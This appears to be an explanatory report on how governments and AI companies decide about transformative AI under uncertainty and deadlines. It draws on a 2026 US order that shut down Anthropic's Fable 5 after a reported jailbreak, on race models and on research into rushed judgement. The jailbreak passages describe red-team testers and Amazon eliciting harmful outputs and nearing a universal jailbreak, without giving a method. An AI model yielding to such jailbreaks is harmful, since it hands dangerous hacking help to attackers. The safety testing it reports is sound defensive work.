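# Deciding about transformative AI under uncertainty and time pressure

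## Who decides about transformative AI, and what makes the decisions hard

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition follows Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the foundation then named the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky listed three kinds of system that would probably qualify. The first could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that remakes the economy. The second could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. The third is technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to drive a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

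The definition depends on a system's effects, not on whether it resembles a human mind. It therefore covers more than artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can) and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every domain). A system that did little except read papers and design experiments could be transformative if it sped up science enough. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and thought any defensible view of the date had to be very uncertain.

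### The decision-makers and their options

A powerful actor here means a person or small group whose decision binds a state or a leading AI company. In government, these are heads of government, the security councils that advise them on defence and intelligence, and ministers who control particular policy tools such as export licences. In a company, the chief executive decides what to train and sell, and the board can usually overrule or dismiss the chief executive. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that President Trump met AI executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, at the White House on 29 September 2026, while some people were calling for a slowdown.

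The main choices these decision-makers face are to release, restrict, pause, race, bargain with a rival or hand decisions to AI. A company can release a model or hold it back. A government can restrict a model already on the market, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. A pause goes further and stops development. US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

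Governments can race and bargain at the same time. After a summit with President Xi Jinping of China in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and estimated its lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that he ranked this agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, but VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included it.

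Bargains of this kind may be possible only while the winner is uncertain. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that before anyone knows who will reach superintelligence first, each rival should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If u(x) is the value of holding a share x, and u(0) = 0, this means u(0.2) > 0.2 × u(1), which holds whenever each additional share is worth less than the one before. Once one rival has won, sharing would leave it with less, so it has no reason to share. The argument weakens even earlier, as soon as one side grows confident of winning. Trump gave the American lead as his reason for not opening up US work to China.

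In November 2026, AI company leaders publicly disagreed about whether humans should willingly hand over decisions to AI, according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reported Amodei's reply that turning over governance to AI is a bad idea. He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice because many particular tasks consist of making decisions. People can also hand over decisions without choosing to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

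Each of these headings covers many different courses of action. The option space, which is all the courses of action open to the decision-maker, including those nobody has thought of yet, grows quickly. Anyone proposing a pause has to specify which systems it covers, how long it lasts, who checks compliance and what ends it. If each of those four points has only three possibilities, there are 81 different pauses, before counting combinations of a pause with a bargain or a restriction.

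### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Decision-makers can be ignorant in different ways, and methods that suit one kind of ignorance fail for another. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases where people know, from calculation or past records, how often each outcome occurs among similar instances. A company that filters dangerous requests to a chatbot faces risk in this sense. After millions of requests, it can count how often the filter fails and predict next month's failures fairly well if users do not change their behaviour.

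Knight uses "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. One example is whether the United States and China will keep an unwritten understanding about military AI. The possible outcomes are clear, but there are too few similar understandings in the past to estimate the odds by counting how many were kept.

Knight added that the difference hardly matters to someone facing a single isolated case, who will act on how likely the outcomes feel either way. He also thought that sensible people rarely treat a case as isolated, since gains and losses tend to offset each other over a lifetime of gambles. He made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. Some choices about transformative AI look like that exception because they could result in a lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can practically reverse, and later gambles could not make up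 the loss.

Deep uncertainty is worse again. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, use the term where experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the causal model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. The question whether to let AI systems build their own successors has all three:

- **The causal model.** Each generation of AI researchers might improve the next by more than the last improvement, or the gains might fade after one burst. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.
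- **The probabilities.** An Anthropic safety lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* recalls. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good".
- **The values.** Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that losing all agency and control would be a terrible price for curing cancer. A patient with cancer might weigh the two differently.

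Marchau and colleagues place these situations on a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance. Low on the scale, analysts can list a few futures and attach a probability to each. Higher up, they still have a short list but no probabilities. Deep uncertainty begins where the list grows very long, or where analysts know only that they do not know. Mistaking one level for another can lead to serious errors. Most forecasts of passenger traffic through the Channel Tunnel ignored low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators might make in response, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than predicted. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists overconfidence, missed opportunities and policies vulnerable to surprise as the dangers of assuming that one knows the future.

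### Decision rules and decision procedures

A decision rule determines which option is right, given a description of the options, the possible states of the world and the outcomes. A decision procedure is the series of steps a person or group takes to reach a choice. Suppose a minister has three hours to decide whether to restrict a model. One rule would be to choose the option with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability. One procedure would be to telephone two advisers, have them argue opposite sides, and decide at five o'clock. The minister could follow this procedure faithfully and still choose an option that is wrong by the rule, or guess and choose the right one.

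Philosophers usually call the standard for a right decision a criterion of rightness. In *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, Thorstad gives a simple reason to distinguish this standard from the procedure people use to decide. People often do well by accepting the default option, but nobody would conclude that an option is right because it is the default. His main example is the Thames flood wall. London needs it to last until 2100, but climate models cannot reliably forecast local water levels that far ahead. Planners can test possible heights against many combinations of water level and urban growth, use the results to find new designs, then revise the scenarios and test again. Thorstad regards this as a heuristic, a procedure that deliberately ignores some information so that people can focus on what matters most. On his reading, it does not compete with theories of what makes a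 decision right. Robust satisficing aims at acceptable results across the widest range of plausible futures, and it raises the same question because different writers can treat it as a standard or as a procedure.

The distinction between rules and procedures matters under time pressure because a correct rule can be impossible to apply in an hour. The useful question is then which procedure comes closest to the decisions the rule would require in the time available. Rules and procedures also fail in different ways. Hiring more analysts will not settle a disagreement among ministers about how much a small chance of catastrophe should count, and a better theory of choice will not help if nobody consulted the one adviser who doubted the intelligence. Thorstad points out that institutions can bear more deliberation than individuals, and that they face higher stakes and a greater need to explain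 themselves. Most of that extra capacity takes time to use, so a government with an hour to decide loses much of its advantage over a single person.

### Why deadlines may shorten

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They start from the growth of research effort, which for humans is about 4% a year. They estimate that in early 2025 the computing power for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running a model of a given ability about tenfold. Together these would allow 2.5 × 10 = 25 times as many equally able AI "researchers" each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. AI adds little to the growth of total research effort while it does only a small share of the world's research, but once it contributes as much as people do, the total starts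 to grow at close to the AI rate.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold rise in total effort, or a little under a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human effort, for a total increase of about ten million-fold. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the projected increase is still about a thousand times larger.

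To show what such a pace would mean for people in charge, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925, so that every interval shrinks to a tenth. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, begins in October 1926 instead of 1942. The bombing of Hiroshima follows about three months later instead of three years. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. On the same scale, Harry Truman, who became president 116 days before Hiroshima, has less than twelve days to find out what the bomb is and decide whether to use it.

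Tenfold faster technological change would make decisions harder because human thought and politics would keep their old pace. If they sped up equally, the same events would simply happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to one in which technology changes as it did over the last century, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. At ten times the pace, as much change would happen in 15 days as happens in 150 days now, and as much in a four-year presidential term as in forty years now.

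Progress may well be slower than this. In the compressed history, for example, the Manhattan Project needed enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and quicker thinking alone would not have let the builders finish them in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the speed-up would be uneven, greatest in mathematics, computer science and simulation and smallest where experiments are slow or costly. They reply that the average could still be very high, and that with so much more thinking available, researchers would get far more out of each experiment. The strength of this reply depends on whether thought can replace equipment. If it can, even partly, the thousandfold margin leaves room for a lot of error. But if some physical step is indispensable, extra researchers add nothing until somebody completes it. The tenfold allowance for such obstacles is an assumption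 that MacAskill and Moorhouse chose as cautious, and it isn't based on any measurement.

Institutions might also speed up by using AI for better forecasts, quicker analysis and go-betweens in negotiations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* grants that AI advisers could help a great deal, but expects much of the help to come late. A small group might use AI to seize power before anyone has advisers good enough to prevent it. Treaties can take years to negotiate. In early 2025, civil servants in the United States and Britain who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments can remove some of these delays, for instance by changing procurement rules or notice periods, so the argument that institutions will speed up too is strongest where governments make such changes early.

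By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work of building AI. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that each new version directly speeds up development of the next. Amodei acknowledged that there may have to be limits on AI that creates new versions of itself, and said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own.

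### The order of the steps

A powerful actor facing such a choice should first check whether the deadline is real, because a false one rules out every slower and better method for no reason. If time really is short, leaders should next protect their own judgement and that of their advisers from the effects of haste. They should then look for the facts the choice depends on, and after that decide whether to act now or wait for better evidence. Acting now requires a decision rule that still works when people dispute the probabilities. If there are too many options to apply the rule to each one, the actor can take the first option that is good enough, choose by lot, or commit early to a long-term target. Rules and triggers (observable conditions that set off an agreed response) come last in this order because they depend on all the earlier steps, but governments and companies have to agree on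 them before the crisis begins.

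## Checking whether the deadline is real

A deadline is a claim that acting after a certain time will turn out worse than acting before it. Leaders can check that claim, often in a few minutes, by finding out who set the deadline, what would happen if it passed, and whether a smaller, reversible step would postpone it. If nobody can describe what would change one minute after the deadline, there is probably more time than it seems.

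### Who sets the deadline

Some deadlines come from events. If attackers are already using a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards) against a power grid, the damage grows every hour and nobody can negotiate an extension. We can test such a deadline by estimating how fast the harm is spreading. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, and two of them bear on time: how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily somebody could obtain it.

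A deadline set by a rival depends on a forecast of what the rival will do. A company might rush a release because it expects a competitor to launch next week, while the competitor rushes for the same reason. The company can check the deadline by looking for evidence of the competitor's abilities and plans, and an agreement between the two could remove it.

The penalties for missing a deadline set by a court, regulator or ministry are usually real, but the authority that chose the date can also change it, so it is worth asking what would persuade it to allow more time. Decision-makers also set their own deadlines when they announce a launch, a summit or a share sale. Moving one of these dates costs money or causes embarrassment, and people who have worked towards it for months may forget that they chose it.

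One deadline can also depend on another. A ministry that tells a company to act within the hour normally cites an event as the reason. The company then has to check whether the ministry will carry out its threat and whether the event justifies the hurry. Both questions came up in June 2026, when the US government acted against Anthropic's newest models.

### The order against Anthropic, 9 to 12 June 2026

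Much about this episode is still disputed. Hoefer (2026) cautioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything on the public record was second-hand, and that much of it came from people with a stake in how others understood the episode.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defending computer systems, and released Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking, to the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

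The safeguards had known weaknesses from the first day. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote on 9 June that his team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, reported that the institute called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

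On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Jassy had mentioned the jailbreak on a scheduled White House call about something else, and that officials then sent him to Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, summarising a Politico report, instead says Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

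The timetable for Friday 12 June comes from these reports and from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before noon | Bessent, White House cyber director Sean Cairncross, chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials meet about the model | Hindustan Times |
| About noon | Officials first contact Dario Amodei, who joins the discussions within about 75 minutes | Hindustan Times, from a person close to Anthropic |
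| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
| Afternoon | Amodei takes part in three calls with officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Hindustan Times |
| About 2:30 pm | The 90 minutes run out | |
| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter reaches Anthropic | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios |

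If these times are right, the 90 minutes may have begun before Amodei joined the first call. They ran out almost three hours before the letter came, and Fable 5 stayed available for more than four hours after that. Officials may have needed the time to negotiate and draft the order. But none of the accounts mentions an attack expected at 2:30 pm, so the 90 minutes were probably how long the administration was willing to wait.

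The threat behind the deadline was nonetheless real. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The legal basis was uncertain, but with only a few hours to comply, Anthropic could do little to contest it. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that remote access to software had not counted as an export under the department's own published opinions.

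The two sides disagree about whether officials asked before they threatened. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours", and another official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Politico that nobody had begged or asked, and that the company got only a deadline, with no details of the threat.

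Accounts of Amodei's answer also differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. Another told Axios that the company had immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, according to Daily Sabah. Both versions could be partly true, because Amodei could have disputed that the flaw was serious and still offered to work on it, and officials waiting for a yes within 90 minutes might well have taken that as a no.

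### What each side knew

Officials had Amazon's findings, and a White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, had reviewed them and saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. Officials may have had a second motive. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the administration suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this in the talks about Fable.

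Herrera and Nolan add, citing the Washington Post, that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak may have given some officials an opportunity to take a step they already wanted. Anthropic spent its calls arguing about the jailbreak, and winning that argument might not have lifted the deadline.

Anthropic knew more about the model but less about the complaint. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had then found and reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic judged that the report showed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research in it.

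There was no agreed limit that either side could use to settle the matter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary and based on no formal test or threshold.

### What another day would have cost and taught

Anthropic could restore a model after switching it off, but nobody could undo a cyberattack carried out with Fable 5 or take back a copy that a foreign laboratory had made by training on its answers. This supports the officials' wish to take the model down first and argue later. It gives less support to the order they issued, which covered both models, had no end date, and cut off the partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence.

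A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is true, Anthropic could have avoided the deadline with a short voluntary suspension and kept some say over when it ended. The company had a serious reason to resist, because it thought that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, no leading developer could release anything. But Anthropic could have announced a two-day suspension as a chance to test the claim without conceding that a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall.

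The most useful test was to try Amazon's technique on other models. Government scientists could probably have done this within a day, since Amazon had already written down the method. Anthropic later reported from its own tests that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

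The danger of waiting that extra day depends on what officials feared. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so one more would have lengthened the exposure by about a third. If weaker public models could do the same things, Amazon's technique added almost no danger on any of those days. A universal jailbreak would have been far more dangerous, and the British team was making progress towards one. Comparing models on Amazon's prompts would not have helped officials assess that risk, or the risk from a Chinese group with access to Mythos.

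The repair took until the end of June, so a day would not have been enough. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

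Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, finding that they had "appropriate safeguards" in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that this effectively restored the status quo, although Anthropic promised the government early access to future models for testing.

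The models could come back in three weeks, but some effects outlasted the order, because companies and investors had learned that the government might withdraw a model within a day. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation, yet a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the letter amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would now avoid antagonizing the White House. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that controls lasting longer than a "temporary blip" would be bad for US technology firms.

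### Deadlines made by rivals

A government can postpone a deadline it set itself, but when the pressure comes from a rival, each side may feel forced to move even though both would prefer more time. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe need not slow them down.

In Tan's model, two rivals are deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the second mover receives a share S and the first mover keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Let L be the expected payoff from moving first and F the payoff from moving second. Then the advantage of going first is:

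L − F = [(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I] − [SπV − (1 − π)D]

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The catastrophe term appears in both brackets and cancels. So if S is below one half, each rival prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system is safe with probability 0.8, V is 10, I is 1 and D is 100. Moving first has an expected payoff of 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and moving second has −20, so moving first is better by 7. If D doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −33 and −40, and the difference is still 7.

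With D at 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 26.25, but each rival prefers going first to going second once V passes 1.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because in it both rivals race although the winner expects to lose by it. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 51.25 and leaves the lower one where it was, so a worse catastrophe makes the region wider. (Tan's third proposition subtracts the limits in the wrong order, but the conclusion holds.)

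The result depends heavily on what happens if a rival waits. F is the payoff to someone whose opponent deploys now. If neither deploys, both get zero for the moment, which is better than −13 or −20. A rival who could count on the other to hold back would therefore hold back too, and a larger D would strengthen that choice. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will press on. As Tan acknowledges, a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon starts before the race and finds that stable cooperation is possible when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. A leader facing such a deadline needs to know whether the rival is about to deploy, and evidence that the rival is working hard on AI is not enough to show that.

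The cancellation also fails if catastrophe harms the first mover more than the second. Tan suggests making developers post a deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed without independent safety certification. In the example, an extra expected penalty equal to the first mover's own share of the catastrophe would raise the value at which racing is worthwhile from 1.25 to 26.25. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the first mover count the harm to both sides in full, and Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the damage from global ruin.

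D also doesn't cancel if one rival is more careful than the other. With S = 0, the advantage of going first then also includes D times the difference between one's own chance of deploying safely and the rival's. Leaders who think they are safer than the rival will therefore hurry more as the danger grows. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The same term favours waiting when the rival is more careful, so an honest comparison of safety practices could change the decision in either direction.

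Sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to race, but only slowly as the share grows. If the second mover were sure of 20%, the share in the bargain MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, the value at which racing becomes worthwhile would rise only from 1.25 to about 2.1. Raising it to the level that would be best for both sides together would take a share of about 49%. These figures leave out risk aversion, which made the 20% bargain attractive.

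Reliable monitoring could help by showing that the rival is still far from being able to deploy. That would remove the deadline for a time, so each side could weigh the risks without rushing. Tan warns that the same monitoring could set off a sprint later, when it reveals that the rival is nearly ready.

### How far ahead the leader is

A country that believes in such a race needs to know how much time its lead gives it. Most published estimates of the American lead over China are shorter than Trump's figure of a year or more. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

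Other measurements depend on which models the testers compare. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were four to seven months behind the best closed models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, it had estimated six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro matched an American model released eight months earlier and concluded that the gap was widening, but The Decoder noted that independent measurements showed it staying roughly constant.

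Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, said that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The index put the American lead in March at 2.7%. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, that figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. On the usual scale, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. A model could come that close in conversation and still be months behind on harder work.

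The ranking also changes quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). By November the gap with the US seemed to be growing, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave estimates of up to nine months. It attributed the change to tighter access to chips and better American defences against distillation, which is training one model on another's output. All these comparisons use released models, so an unreleased model on either side could make them wrong.

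The lead also depends on what the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. If American companies held new models back for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the lead might barely shrink. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. On this view, a leader that slows down can also delay the date when its rival catches up, which a forecast based on the rival's past speed would miss.

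Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down and got no clear answer. Without such a figure, officials can always say that the lead is too small and the deadline still applies.

Even the low estimates leave time for the kind of check that Anthropic and the government skipped in June. If the rival keeps its speed, a week's delay uses up about 3% of a seven-month lead and 6% of a four-month one. The race alone therefore doesn't require a government that is months ahead of China to decide within hours, though a company whose closest competitor is another American laboratory may have much less time to spare.

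## How time pressure changes the judgement of leaders and their advisers

When a deadline is real, leaders have to decide with less thought than they would like. Psychologists have studied what people give up first under time pressure, and which shortcuts do little harm to their decisions. Most of the evidence comes from students, firefighters and past military crises, so how well it applies to AI depends on how closely those situations resemble the ones powerful actors now face.

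### Speeding up, filtering and switching

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), Payne, Bettman and Johnson recorded how 16 students at Duke University chose between gambles. Each student made 40 choices, each among four gambles with four possible outcomes. The screen hid the payoffs and probabilities behind boxes that opened only while the student pointed the mouse at them, so the computer could log what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Half the choices had a 15-second limit. Students in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds without a time limit.

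Under the time limit, students opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each look instead of 0.67. The share of their time spent on the most likely outcome rose from 37% to 40%. They also shifted slightly from examining one gamble at a time to comparing all the gambles on a single outcome. A second group of ten students, who had 25 seconds, also sped up, but they became only a little more selective about what they looked at and did not change their method.

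Payne and colleagues concluded that people may respond to time pressure first by working faster, then by dropping the less important information, and finally by switching to a simpler strategy. The evidence for the last step is weak. One measure of the switch just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although another passed it, and they inferred the order by comparing two small groups.

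The students also got better at choosing under time pressure. In their first 20 choices, those with a time limit captured about 33% of the possible gain over choosing at random, against 63% for those without one. In the last 20, the figures were 63% with a limit and 61% without. A session took no more than 45 minutes, so people can adapt quickly if they face the same kind of problem repeatedly. A head of government deciding for the first time whether to shut down a widely used AI model hasn't had that practice, unless they got it from exercises like the ones RAND has held with officials.

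### Why a crude method can beat a careful one

In the same report, Payne and colleagues used a computer simulation to find out which strategies survive a tight limit. They measured time in elementary steps, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers or multiplying them. They scored each strategy as follows:

accuracy = (value of the chosen option − value of a random choice) / (value of the best option − value of a random choice)

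A score of 1 means that the strategy found the best option, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In full weighing, the most careful strategy, a decision-maker rates an option on every criterion, multiplies each rating by the criterion's importance, adds up the results and moves on to the next option. In elimination by aspects, the decision-maker starts with the most important criterion and drops every option that falls below a cutoff, then does the same with the next criterion until one option is left.

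With unlimited time, full weighing scores 1 by definition. With only 50 steps, it scored between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the type of problem, while elimination scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The largest problems, which had eight options and eight criteria, show why. Full weighing needs about 400 steps for these, so after 50 it has rated roughly one option and has not examined the other seven. In about 50 steps, elimination can check most of the options on the most important criterion and discard the bad ones. Even a random pick from the remaining options is better than a random pick from all eight. Taking the first option that meets a set standard also involves examining options one at a time, and it scored only 0.04 to 0.30.

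Scores for careful weighing recovered quickly when more time was allowed. With 100 steps, careful weighing scored 0.77 to 0.82, while elimination scored only 0.60 to 0.73. A minister who has a whole afternoon should therefore not copy the methods used for a ten-minute decision.

The simulation included things that a real crisis often lacks, including a complete list of options, a number for every rating and agreed weights. Elimination can also throw out an excellent option that narrowly misses one cutoff. If a government starts by ruling out every action it can't reverse, it may discard the only way to prevent a disaster. The result is still a good reason to look briefly at every option before studying any in depth.

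In these experiments, participants lost nothing until time ran out. In many crises, losses grow while people deliberate, for example when attackers are already using a stolen model. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which delay reduced the payoff. Participants mostly adapted well, but those told to aim for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort. Trying hard to be right can make people worse off if they spend time on precision they don't need.

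### Recognising a familiar situation

Experts in a hurry often act without comparing options. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about their most demanding incidents. They identified 156 moments at which a commander could have done more than one thing. The commanders made about 78% of these decisions in under a minute. In 127 cases they recognised the situation as typical and knew what to do, and in only 18 did they compare options. Many denied having made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

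In Klein's later, more detailed account, the commander recognises a pattern, thinks of one plausible action and imagines carrying it out in this particular building. If the imagined action works, the commander orders it; if not, the commander adjusts it or turns to the next most plausible action. This is fast because the commander examines only one option at a time, and it works well if experience brings a good option to mind first.

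Recognition also helps experts notice when something doesn't fit. In one incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the centre of the fire at the back. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. The officer could not explain this but ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers thought the warning had been that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit together.

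Commanders made decisions very differently during a fire at an oil pumping station. The fire burned for about a week and was unlike anything the local commanders had seen, and at first nobody was clearly in charge. Of the 22 decisions recorded there, the commanders reached eight by deliberating, usually in a group, and had to invent the options for another four. Together, these made up 55% of the decisions, compared with 13% in all the other incidents. When experienced people no longer recognised familiar patterns, they went back to slow methods and brought in consultants.

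The interviews show how experts decide quickly, but not whether their quick decisions are good, because the researchers did not grade whether the decisions were correct. The interviews also relied on memory, often of events more than a year old.

### When to trust intuition about AI

Klein has spent much of his career studying successful intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying its failures. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust if the surroundings are regular enough to give reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under conditions like these.

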